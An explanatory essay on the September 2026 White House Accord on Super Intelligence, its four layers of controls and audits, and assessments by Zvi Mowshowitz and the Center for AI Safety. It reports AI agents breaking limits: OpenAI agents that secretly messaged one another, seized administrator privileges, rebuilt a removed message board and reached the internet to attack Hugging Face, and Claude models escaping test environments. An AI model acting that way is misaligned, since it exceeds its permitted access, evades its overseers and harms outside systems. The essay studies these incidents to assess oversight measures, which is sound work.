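# How AI safety writers judged the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence

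## What the accord says and how it came to be signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a short voluntary agreement on AI safety. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed that each should monitor its most capable models for dangerous abilities, check that its safety controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee this work. The accord sets no penalty for a company that does none of this.

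The agreement drew close attention from people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of them had long wanted controls and outside audits, and the accord included both, but nobody could enforce them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, were among those who published assessments in the following weeks. The value of sensible safeguards without a legal duty, an enforcer and a penalty behind them depends a good deal on the accord's wording.

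Trump published the document on Truth Social, his social network, as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some commentators prefer that title, including Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. Reports also differ on the document's length. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it a one-page pact, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts two pages because the signatures take up a page of their own.

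Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) warn in *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Researchers usually reserve the term for a machine far more capable than any human being. On the day the accord was signed, Trump also signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are now to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, and Trump also called on Congress to put the new name into law. The new name doesn't change the companies' promises, which concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, whether or not they surpass people.

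Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which he founded and which is now part of SpaceX. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the keynote at its developer conference that day.

### The four layers

*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI published on webindia123, goes through the text almost clause by clause. The signatories begin with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and should earn the trust of its customers and the public as it does so. To put this principle into practice, they set out "four layers of controls and audits".

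The first layer consists of internal controls. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities (what the models can do) and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), both during training and after deployment. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of areas to watch. In these areas, a capable model could help someone do great damage, for example by breaking into a network or making a pathogen or poison. Companies should also ensure that the models themselves do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

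The second layer is an internal review team, because controls can fail without anyone noticing. The company should empower this team to make sure that "controls, monitoring, and detection" operate as intended and that someone fixes any problems. For example, if a company's software is supposed to raise an alarm when an AI agent under test connects to an outside network, the review team would check whether it works, even if the engineers who wrote it believe it does, and make sure they repair any faults.

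In the third layer, each company should work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who also assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. An auditor ordinarily examines procedures and records, while an AI evaluator usually tests the models themselves. The wording permits either, so a company could meet this part of the accord by choosing an auditor, without any outsider testing its models.

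The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it should ensure that the company fixes any problem they identify. Directors can therefore learn about problems from people other than the managers responsible for launching products, but the board still makes the final decision.

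The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. They expect the four layers together to reassure customers, the public and the companies themselves that the technology works as its makers intend.

The accord says that companies "should implement" internal controls, which is the language of a recommendation, though the Associated Press wrote that they "would" do so and ANI wrote that the document "mandates" the four layers. The wording is firmer at the end, in the passage on legislation. There the signatories write that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which would make a voluntary practice a legal requirement. They also describe the controls and audits as critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and declare that each company is committed to them.

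The accord's sentence about codifying commits nobody to propose a bill or even to support one. Its wording is "may make sense" and "over time," and Trump promised the same day not to restrict the industry. Some readings have been more generous. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* carried a summary saying the White House was already weighing whether to turn the framework into binding regulation, which the text does not support. The sentence is still somewhat useful to anyone who later wants a law, because six companies have now signed on to the view that one might be reasonable.

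### What the text leaves out

The accord contains no penalty for a company that breaks its word and appoints no enforcer to decide whether one has. It does not provide for government review of the companies' controls or the auditors' work, and it does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. The lack of publication may matter most, because public embarrassment is the main sanction for breaking a voluntary commitment. If an auditor reports a serious failure and the board committee does nothing, customers and the public might never learn of it.

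The phrase "operating as intended", used in the clauses on both the internal team and the external auditor, leaves a less obvious gap, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. An auditor who follows the wording closely would compare the controls with the company's own plan for them, and would have no mandate to ask whether that plan was good enough. A company with weak controls that worked as designed could therefore pass. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, makes the more general complaint that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

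The arrangement resembles the one for corporate accounting. American public companies also have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee of the board, but the law requires them. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. Investors can read the auditor's opinion, and accountants have agreed standards for judging a company's books. The accord's signatories have left their standards to be settled at future meetings.

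On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a separate order that set up a federal review of some frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished*. That review is also voluntary. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order, which placed requirements on developers, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The accord does not require companies to take part in the June review, so a company could keep every promise in the accord without ever showing a model to the government.

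It is also unclear how much the four layers add to what the companies were already doing. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the Associated Press report on the signing, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported that the companies already took some of the measures in some form or had promised them before. Several of the companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House in 2023.

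### The pressures behind the signing

During the summer of 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, broke into systems they had no permission to enter. Mascellino links the accord's clause on hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and gained access to other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had also gone beyond the limits of a test. The best-known case was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The accord's clause is not limited to released products, which matters because these incidents happened during tests. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the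 company's models began hacking outside systems. An empowered review team that reports to a board committee is a reasonable remedy for that kind of failure if the committee heeds the team's warnings.

Amodei (2026) had meanwhile asked for much more than controls and audits. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up, a policy he calls pacing. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of agents pursuing a goal nobody had set them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The White House had no sympathy for this. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman",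 and on the morning of the signing Trump told an audience in Washington, "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. He also refused to support calls for "guardrails". An accord that both Amodei and Trump could sign was never likely to limit how fast companies made models more capable.

Amodei's essay provides a standard for judging the accord because it describes in some detail what he thought the industry needed. He did not ask for a halt to training. The 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to him because researchers could not learn much from the weak models of that time about how powerful ones go wrong. He argued that they can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan for gaining that time has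 three steps.

The first is for every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to this at once and called on governments to require it of the other companies. The accord's external auditor is a weaker version of the same idea, because the text does not guarantee the auditor any particular level of access or require it to report incidents to anyone outside the company.

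Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need the government's support. The accord's regular meetings could produce the standards, but the accord sets no limits on speed. It also contains nothing resembling his third step, an attempt by democratic governments to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The United States and China had agreed only the week before to open a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump made clear on the day of the signing that he did not want to go much further, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

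### What the president and the companies said about it

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The comparison is odd, because courts enforce a constitution as law. His other phrase, "tremendous self-policing", fits the text better. He also described oversight arrangements that are not in the text. He said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that within days, after consulting the industry, he would name someone to oversee the agreement. He made these remarks at an impromptu press conference, according to Rugaber and colleagues, and did not explain what powers the committee or the overseer would have. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

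Part of the government's case for leaving safety to the companies was that they were "accepting responsibility" for it thanks to the president's leadership, as David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X. Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Trump credited the industry with "unbelievable growth" and portrayed AI as a race with China that would have a winner and a loser. On that view, a rule that slows American companies does large and certain harm, while companies that want to keep their customers have their own reasons to be careful. Huang made the commercial argument: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Zuckerberg also stressed that the public needs to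 be confident the technology works as intended.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including better ways to make models safe. A rigid rule might lock in methods that ought to improve every few months. A company can also stop without an order, as OpenAI did the day before the signing, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said on television that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

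The argument from trust works only where customers can see what they are trusting. They can notice when a chatbot gives bad answers, but not when a monitoring system fails during a test, and the accord doesn't require anyone to tell them. Sacks's word "responsibility" has a similar weakness. The accord makes companies responsible for safety in the sense that they are in charge of it, but it doesn't make them answerable to anyone else if they do the job badly.

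The administration also had a more immediate political worry, which was that Republican and Democratic communities across the country opposed the data centres the companies wanted to build. The meeting was meant to address public fears about AI. Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to lower energy costs, and he predicted that data centres would become "very popular". These commitments are not among the accord's four layers, but they help explain why Trump was content to sign a safety document after rejecting guardrails that morning.

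Amodei's remarks were the most guarded of any signatory's. He told reporters that "the technology has very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion". He called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as something already achieved.

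## Zvi Mowshowitz: real progress, stated in the administration's language

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that collects each week's AI news and comments on it at length. He also posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. He fears that AI could kill everyone. In *AI #195* (2026), he wrote that we might have AIs capable of overthrowing governments within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but added, "We also might not."

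Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* (2026) that many people listen to his advice in public and in private, and that he is now trusted to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in.

Mowshowitz reportedly considered the accord nonzero actual progress, and thought it had succeeded by expressing substance in the administration's preferred terms. "Nonzero" is faint praise, since it implies that the accord makes the world somewhat safer without indicating by how much. His explanation is more ambitious because it also offers advice. If wording won these signatures, safety advocates should choose their words for the White House more carefully. But the accord might be worth something even if its wording had little to do with Trump's decision to sign.

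### The safeguards in the light of his other writing

Mowshowitz's comments on other events in 2026 give some idea of how well the accord's safeguards address his concerns, though the comments were not about the accord.

Mowshowitz was already following efforts to require outside audits by law. About four months before the signing, he noted in *AI #170*, under the heading "State AI Regulation Levels Up", that Illinois had passed SB 315, which requires model auditing. The accord is broader than SB 315 because it extends outside audits to six large companies at once, but it is weaker because nothing happens to a company that never hires an auditor.

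In the same issue he wrote that AI safety collaborations need a "legal safe harbor", a guarantee that companies can cooperate on safety without breaking the law. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk an antitrust suit. Trump's signature gives the signatories' regular meetings political cover, but a voluntary pact can't change antitrust law. The companies' lawyers may well steer them towards subjects that carry little legal risk. A shared limit on the pace of development would be among the hardest subjects to discuss, and also the most important if Mowshowitz is right about what could happen within a year.

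The accord names three areas of danger as examples of what to monitor. In *AI #197* (December 2026), Mowshowitz warned against relying on such lists. He wrote it after the American government and several large technology companies had urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption. AI would gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance", he wrote, and anyone who expects it to do only a fixed list of things "is reasoning from a bad premise". The accord allows companies to monitor for other dangers, but a company could monitor only the three named areas and still pass its audit.

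Good controls may also treat only part of the problem. In an interview before the accord, summarised in the Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Pick Your Poison*, the host asked Mowshowitz how to interpret the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Either OpenAI had been reckless, or something more basic about powerful models had caused the attack, which would be more frightening the more careful OpenAI had been. Mowshowitz answered "both, and be grateful". He was horrified by the incompetence but also thankful for it, because it let people see this kind of failure in a form that was easy to prevent. He worried, though, that it would also let everyone dismiss the attack as the work of incompetent people.

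The accord's controls and review teams are well suited to catching incompetence, such as a badly isolated test environment or an alarm that nobody had connected. They offer much less protection against a model that pursues the wrong goal and can get around the controls, even at a well-run company. The first layer calls for companies to monitor alignment, but monitoring can only reveal such a problem, and the accord has no instructions for a company that doesn't have a solution.

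Review teams also need employees who feel free to report bad news. On 12 October, less than two weeks after the signing, Mowshowitz published *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026). OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, ostensibly for mishandling sensitive company information. In an open letter, the three said they believed they were fired for their safety advocacy. OpenAI replied that there had been a further breach of trust, which the researchers had not mentioned. Mowshowitz noted that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, which he expected given OpenAI's track record.

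Mowshowitz expected the dismissals to discourage others from speaking, whatever the reason for them. The researchers had asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and he called clear and good rules on this "a key early test". OpenAI said it strongly supported the letter's requests on open discussion and safety auditing. Like the accord, that reply is a promise of good practice that nobody can enforce. Mowshowitz wanted something people could check, and the accord gives outsiders little to check.

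### Why the wording might have won signatures

Mowshowitz's claim about language is a conclusion. The steps towards it that follow are a reconstruction, not his own.

Safety advocates were asking for outside scrutiny of AI companies well before September, and some were asking for far more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, and in November 2025 its governance team published an example of an international agreement to do so. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement begins with a warning that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

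Other advocates had tried making their case in the administration's own terms before the accord. When the administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, responded with *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*. The fund wrote that the United States had "a narrow window to shape global norms" and to "stay ahead in the race", and it presented its proposals as ways to protect American leadership and global stability.

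Most of the accord's vocabulary comes from corporate governance. Executives of large companies are familiar with internal controls, external auditors and board committees, and can promise them without conceding that their products might kill people on a vast scale. Huang and Zuckerberg, who both spoke of the accord in terms of trust, could hardly have signed a statement like MIRI's and then continued selling chips or training models.

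Trump had a similar problem. On the morning of the signing he had refused to support guardrails, a word that suggests limits imposed on a company by someone else. "Controls" suggested limits the company would run itself, so he could endorse them that afternoon without contradicting himself and describe the result as evidence that American companies were leading responsibly. Basu summarised the terms of the day as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If Trump had agreed that catastrophe was likely, he would have had to explain why he wasn't slowing the companies down.

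This account is plausible but hard to confirm, because the wording and the demands changed together. MIRI asked for a ban and Amodei asked for a slower pace. Either would have been a heavy burden on the companies, however politely it was phrased. The accord consisted of measures that several of them had already taken or promised. The effect of the language is unclear without knowing whether Trump would have signed the same four layers if they had come with a warning about human extinction. He might have refused, or he might have signed any document that burdened the industry so little and helped calm the public about data centres.

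An earlier episode also counts against the idea that this White House responds only to cheerful language. In 2026 it ordered Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, a model that raised fears of a wave of cyberattacks. According to Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, officials were also seriously considering requiring companies to get permission before releasing any highly capable new model. He called this "the antithesis of all their previous rhetoric" and complained that the administration had systematically avoided preparing to do it in an orderly way.

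With the Mythos order, the administration restrained a company because it feared a specific danger, despite how it usually talks. Perhaps Trump's officials dislike abstract warnings about extinction but will listen to a concrete one about hackers. If so, the accord's references to cybersecurity, pathogens and chemical threats may have helped it as much as its references to trust. The order also shows that the administration's language is a poor guide to what it will do, which is a reason not to read too much into the accord's wording.

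### What the borrowed language keeps and what it loses

Some of the language is sincere. Mowshowitz himself treats an American lead as a safety matter. In his December issue he wrote that some of AI's new capabilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models (those outsiders can't download) did not have a large lead. Someone who thinks this can mean what they say about American leadership and also ask the government to use the lead to buy time for safety work.

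The think tank RAND combined the two concerns in a single sentence. Eight days before the signing, Clark (2026) described RAND's proposed strategy for the United States in *Import AI 473*. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in the subject. The strategy's stated purpose was to secure American "geopolitical advantage" and also to "ensure humanity's survival with agency" as superintelligence arrives. Its proposals include investment in AI safety, expertise in regulation, tools for understanding the most advanced systems at home and abroad, and technology to verify possible agreements. A government can therefore adopt the language of national advantage without giving up public oversight, so the accord's lack of public oversight was a choice about content and not a result of its language.

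Dry language can also carry an alarming message, even without mentioning extinction. Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it might soon see "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In *AI #193* (2026), Mowshowitz called this a "highly scary sentence" to find in such a filing. A company can face legal consequences for misleading investors in an S-1, which gives readers a reason to take its sentences seriously. The accord is equally dry but isn't backed by the threat of such consequences.

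James Görgen, who writes on technology policy, thinks the accord's endorsement of self-policing makes matters worse. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, argues that companies had been betting on self-regulation and that Trump's signature made it state policy. OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, yet the government did not ask for the right to be told about the next such incident.

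Görgen goes slightly too far when he writes that the accord hands audits over to the companies' own boards, since the auditor is supposed to be independent and external, though it does report to a board committee. Görgen's larger objection is that politicians can now answer every demand for a law by pointing to the accord. If they can, the accord might do more harm than its modest safeguards do good, and the effect Mowshowitz calls "nonzero" would be negative. Whether this happens depends on what lawmakers do.

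The accord's emphasis on trust could also discourage companies from publishing what auditors find. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring system misses half of its agents' attempts to break into other computers. Publishing that finding could make models safer, because other companies could check for the same fault, but a company trying to reassure customers has a strong reason to keep it quiet. The accord could have required publication and still kept its businesslike language.

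Using the administration's language therefore preserved the measures that companies could take without slowing down or answering to outsiders. It is less clear that the language caused the other measures to be dropped. Trump and the companies had their own reasons to resist a slower pace and legal penalties, and would probably have resisted them in a blunter text too. Mowshowitz's "progress" is a fair description of what survived, but the accord's success should not be taken as evidence that the same method would win the measures that were dropped.

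### What the new name does to the debate

The administration's most unusual term is "Super Intelligence", its new name for all AI. In the first days the press treated it as a curiosity. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* and The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) both used "AI" for the technology, and the second put the new name in quotation marks.

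The change takes a useful word away from people who worry about machines that surpass humans. MIRI's proposal to prohibit superintelligence would leave a great deal of ordinary software alone, but an official who has learned to write "Super Intelligence" for everything from spam filters to chatbots could read it as a proposal to ban the whole industry. Under the new usage, RAND's phrase about humanity's survival through "the transition to Superintelligence" would describe a transition that humanity survived years ago.

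The accord's popular title is misleading. A casual reader could conclude that the White House has reached an agreement on machines far more capable than people, when it has endorsed audits of whatever the companies are building. Hiscott and Hendrycks therefore warn their readers, who are more likely than most to know the older meaning of "super intelligence."

The name may help politicians take superintelligence seriously. They have sometimes treated it as science fiction, and a term is harder to dismiss when the government uses it officially. But officials can also get used to the word without thinking about the idea. They may even worry less if they apply it to ordinary software, such as a program that drafts their emails.

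So far, writers on AI safety have mostly kept using their earlier terms. In his issue of 19 November, Mowshowitz wrote of "superintelligent AI researchers", clearly meaning AIs that outperform human researchers. His issue of 5 November has a section on the difficulty of aligning "a Smarter Than Human Intelligence", which means the same thing without using the disputed word. Another section is headed "Artificial Intelligence" in square brackets, followed by the line "Nothing will stand up to superintelligence". The brackets may be a joke about the renaming.

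Such workarounds are adequate for a newsletter whose readers know the subject, but less so for a law, and Trump has asked Congress to write the new name into one. A statute that used "Super Intelligence" for all AI would need another term for systems that surpass humans before it could set special rules for them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, offers one solution. It defines AI in general and "artificial superintelligence" separately. The second definition covers any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Regulators would struggle to test for that before it was too late, but the definition depends on what a system can do, so it would work under any name Congress chose.

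## The Center for AI Safety: the newsletter's account of the signing

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter is for a wider public than Mowshowitz's readers, who follow AI closely and already know most of the arguments. It comes out about every two weeks, in writing and as a free podcast, and opens with "No technical background required." The Center also publishes a textbook, runs a course on AI safety and campaigns for changes in policy, so its newsletter is partly a news digest and partly an interested party's view of the news.

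The Center's newsletter covered the signing in issue 83, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, published on 13 October 2026, two weeks after the event. Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, wrote it.

### What the newsletter told its readers

Hiscott and Hendrycks introduce the accord as a document "detailing voluntary commitments to AI safety practices", published by the White House and signed by six American companies. They give the date, name the companies and note that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Their introduction does not call the accord a success or a failure, and the Center's arguments elsewhere do not justify reading a verdict into it.

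Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the accord as "voluntary" in their first sentence about it, a word the White House would accept as accurate. This helps readers new to the subject, who might suppose that the companies were required to comply if they had heard only Trump's phrase "morally binding."

The newsletter is also careful with the name. The issue's title leaves out "Super Intelligence", and the item's heading is "The White House Publishes New Accord on AI".

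The same issue covers Team Human, which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe as "a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow down AI". In their introduction, they present the accord and the campaign as separate news items, without connecting them.

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks the public to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown, and tells supporters that the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The Center is therefore taking part in one of the two events its newsletter reports. Its help with the campaign is better evidence of its aims than a neutral summary of the accord could be. Those aims include a slower pace, which the accord doesn't provide, though the Center could still think the accord's audits are worth having.

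Under Team Human's plan, governments would track and guard the specialised chips that companies use to train frontier models, as they already do with the ingredients of nuclear weapons. The United States, China and other major countries would then agree to slow down together, under a watchdog similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of the campaign's publicity comes from video makers, who have more than 300 million subscribers between them. Mark Rober, who makes science videos, accounts for 83 million.

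The organisers want governments involved because, they say, the race to develop AI "punishes anyone who slows down and falls behind". Suppose an external auditor tells a company that its new model can get around the monitoring system. The accord lets the company choose between delaying the model for two months, which would lose it customers to a rival, and releasing it in the hope that nothing goes wrong. An enforced slowdown would remove much of the penalty for being careful, because rivals would have to wait as well.

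Team Human's proposal would be difficult to achieve because it needs the agreement of China and of an American president who opposes guardrails. The accord needed six signatures from companies that gave up very little. Team Human cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that saved the ozone layer, as proof that countries can cooperate. But the manufacturers of ozone-destroying chemicals could sell substitutes, and nobody has a substitute for a frontier model that would earn an AI company as much money.

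### How the Center came to distrust voluntary promises

The Center was more hopeful about similar promises in 2023. That July, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the Biden White House, including a promise to "red team" their models, which means searching for ways the models could cause harm. Four of the seven, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have now signed the accord too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* called the commitments timely and technically well informed, and supported them "as a precedent for cooperation on AI safety and legally binding legislation". That was support for a first step, and much of the step's value depended on a law following it.

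There was still no such federal law in May 2024, when 16 technology organisations made a new set of promises at an international summit in Seoul. They included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which are not among the accord's six signatories. The promises amounted to what Anthropic calls a Responsible Scaling Policy, a company's own rules about which safeguards it must have before its models reach a given level of danger.

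The Center for AI Safety was much less enthusiastic this time. In issue 36 of its newsletter, it accepted that such policies were useful as part of a "defense in depth", a set of imperfect safeguards in which one can fail without causing a disaster. But it argued that companies could break their policies without serious consequences, and that the pursuit of profit could weaken safety practices even at a company with the best intentions. It concluded that binding legal requirements were necessary.

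The Center cited an essay in *The Economist* by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former members of OpenAI's board, who argued that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. In November 2023 they and two other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees and investors revolted, Altman was back within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The independent board committee, the accord's fourth layer, may likewise have the formal power to act on an alarming audit but be unable to use it.

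The Center also argues in Issue 36 that persuading companies to adopt these policies has brought diminishing returns since 2023, and that safety advocates should spend most of their political energy on other things. This is a different complaint from calling the promises worthless. An advocate could believe that the accord makes AI somewhat safer and still regret the time spent negotiating it, if that time could have gone into working on a bill.

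The Center wrote this more than two years before the accord, about different promises. The accord partly meets the Center's objections, since an outside auditor might be the first to notice safety practices wearing down, but it does nothing about the lack of consequences for breaking a promise. That objection would stand even if most companies had kept their promises, because the Center was worried about what happens when keeping one becomes expensive.

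In the same issue, the Center for AI Safety summarised the four sources of catastrophic risk in its textbook. The accord covers them unevenly. It does most about organisational risks, the accidents that happen when people run complicated systems they don't fully understand, as in the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. A review team and an auditor are standard remedies for these. The accord also includes monitoring for biological, chemical and cyber threats, which addresses malicious use, such as a terrorist making a pathogen. Monitoring for alignment and the clause on hacking address "rogue AI", meaning systems that try to escape human control. The accord has no remedy for the fourth source, the race between companies and between countries.

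In 2024 the Center itself proposed regulating computing power. Frontier models need huge numbers of scarce chips, so legal duties on the firms that design, make and rent out those chips would let a government see who was building what. Given that proposal, Nvidia's signature on the accord looks rather odd. Nvidia matters to AI safety mainly because it designs most of the chips, but the four layers deal with a company's controls over its own models and do not cover its chip sales.

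### A government test with private rules

Six weeks before the signing, in issue 79 of 18 August, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported on a voluntary scheme that did involve the government. Companies could submit frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before release so that officials could review the models' cybersecurity capabilities. This appears to be the review that Trump's order of 2 June had called for. Officials explained the finished framework to the big AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August and did not plan to publish the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the meeting was meant to end confusion about how Washington would regulate frontier models, and its headline added that smaller AI companies were unhappy.

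Senate Democrats wrote to officials asking for a detailed public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the private framework.

The accord is public but gives the government no role in checking the companies' work. Under the framework, the government does check it, but by rules the public can't see. People can therefore learn what the companies have promised, but very little about how anyone will judge them.

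In issue 79, the Center also warned that the "voluntary" framework might be mandatory in practice, because the government had already tried several times to restrict access to frontier models on national security grounds. It had used a "supply chain risk" designation, which steers government business away from a supplier, and later export controls. It restricted Anthropic's model Fable in June and had lifted the restrictions by early July, according to the headlines of issues 75 and 76. A company that has watched this happen to a competitor may hand over its model even when the request is voluntary.

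The same could be true of the accord. A signatory might hire an auditor because it fears what the White House would do otherwise, which would give the promise some force beyond its text. But such fear is unreliable, because the administration has not said it would punish a company for ignoring the accord, and it could use the same powers against a company it disliked for other reasons. Under a law, everyone would at least know in advance what the duty was and the consequences of breaking it.

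The longest item in issue 79 was about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it allows a fairly concrete test of the four layers. The Center for AI Safety drew on a talk that OpenAI researchers gave at Black Hat, a security conference. From May, agents in separate test environments left messages for one another and helped one another finish tasks. This seems to have begun when researchers forgot to give a model a file it needed, and it went looking for other models that might have the file. OpenAI didn't notice. It learned that agents had gained administrator privileges on internal systems only when their changes caused an outage on 4 July. The company revoked the privileges, repaired the system, removed the message board and continued training. Within days the agents had built another message board, and from there they reached the internet.

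An internal review team that did its job might have discovered in May or June that nobody was detecting the messages, which counts in the accord's favour. The accord would have helped less after 4 July, because it asks companies to fix problems and OpenAI believed it had fixed this one. None of the four layers would have required OpenAI to stop training until an outsider had confirmed the repair.

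Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the accord can achieve. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months in 2025. So even if the signatories' controls work, they may keep a dangerous ability from criminals for only about half a year. Meta, one of the signatories, said in August that it would soon release the weights of its new model, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the accord, companies are expected to monitor their models after deployment, but Meta can't monitor copies that strangers run on their own computers.

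### The audit that two rivals nearly agreed

Issue 82, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), came out on 29 September, the day of the signing. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models, which would have been a different way to get an outside check.

A rival is in some respects an unusually good tester, because it employs people who know how such models fail and has a strong incentive to find flaws. But it also has a reason to exaggerate what it finds, and the company being tested has a reason to hide its methods. Restricting the tests to public models may have been a way around that secrecy, but it would have excluded unreleased models, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

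The accord asks for an "independent" external auditor without defining independence, so it isn't clear whether a competitor would qualify. The near miss does show how hard such arrangements are to complete. The leaders of both companies spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, yet the companies stopped short of an exchange limited to products that anyone could already use. All six signatories have now promised to bring in an outside auditor, but they haven't yet had to agree on what the auditor may see, which is probably harder.

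### After issue 83

The accord did not appear again in the newsletter's titles or subtitles that autumn. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published on 27 October, covered a run of serious software flaws and AI-assisted attacks that had led some experts to call the month "Black October". Issue 85 led with the midterm elections, which favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, and issue 86 with accusations of recklessness against Anthropic as it went public.

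One likely reason is that there was little to report. The accord had no timetable, and the companies didn't set dates for carrying it out until December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A law would have given a fortnightly newsletter more to follow, such as a deadline, a draft rule or a first fine.

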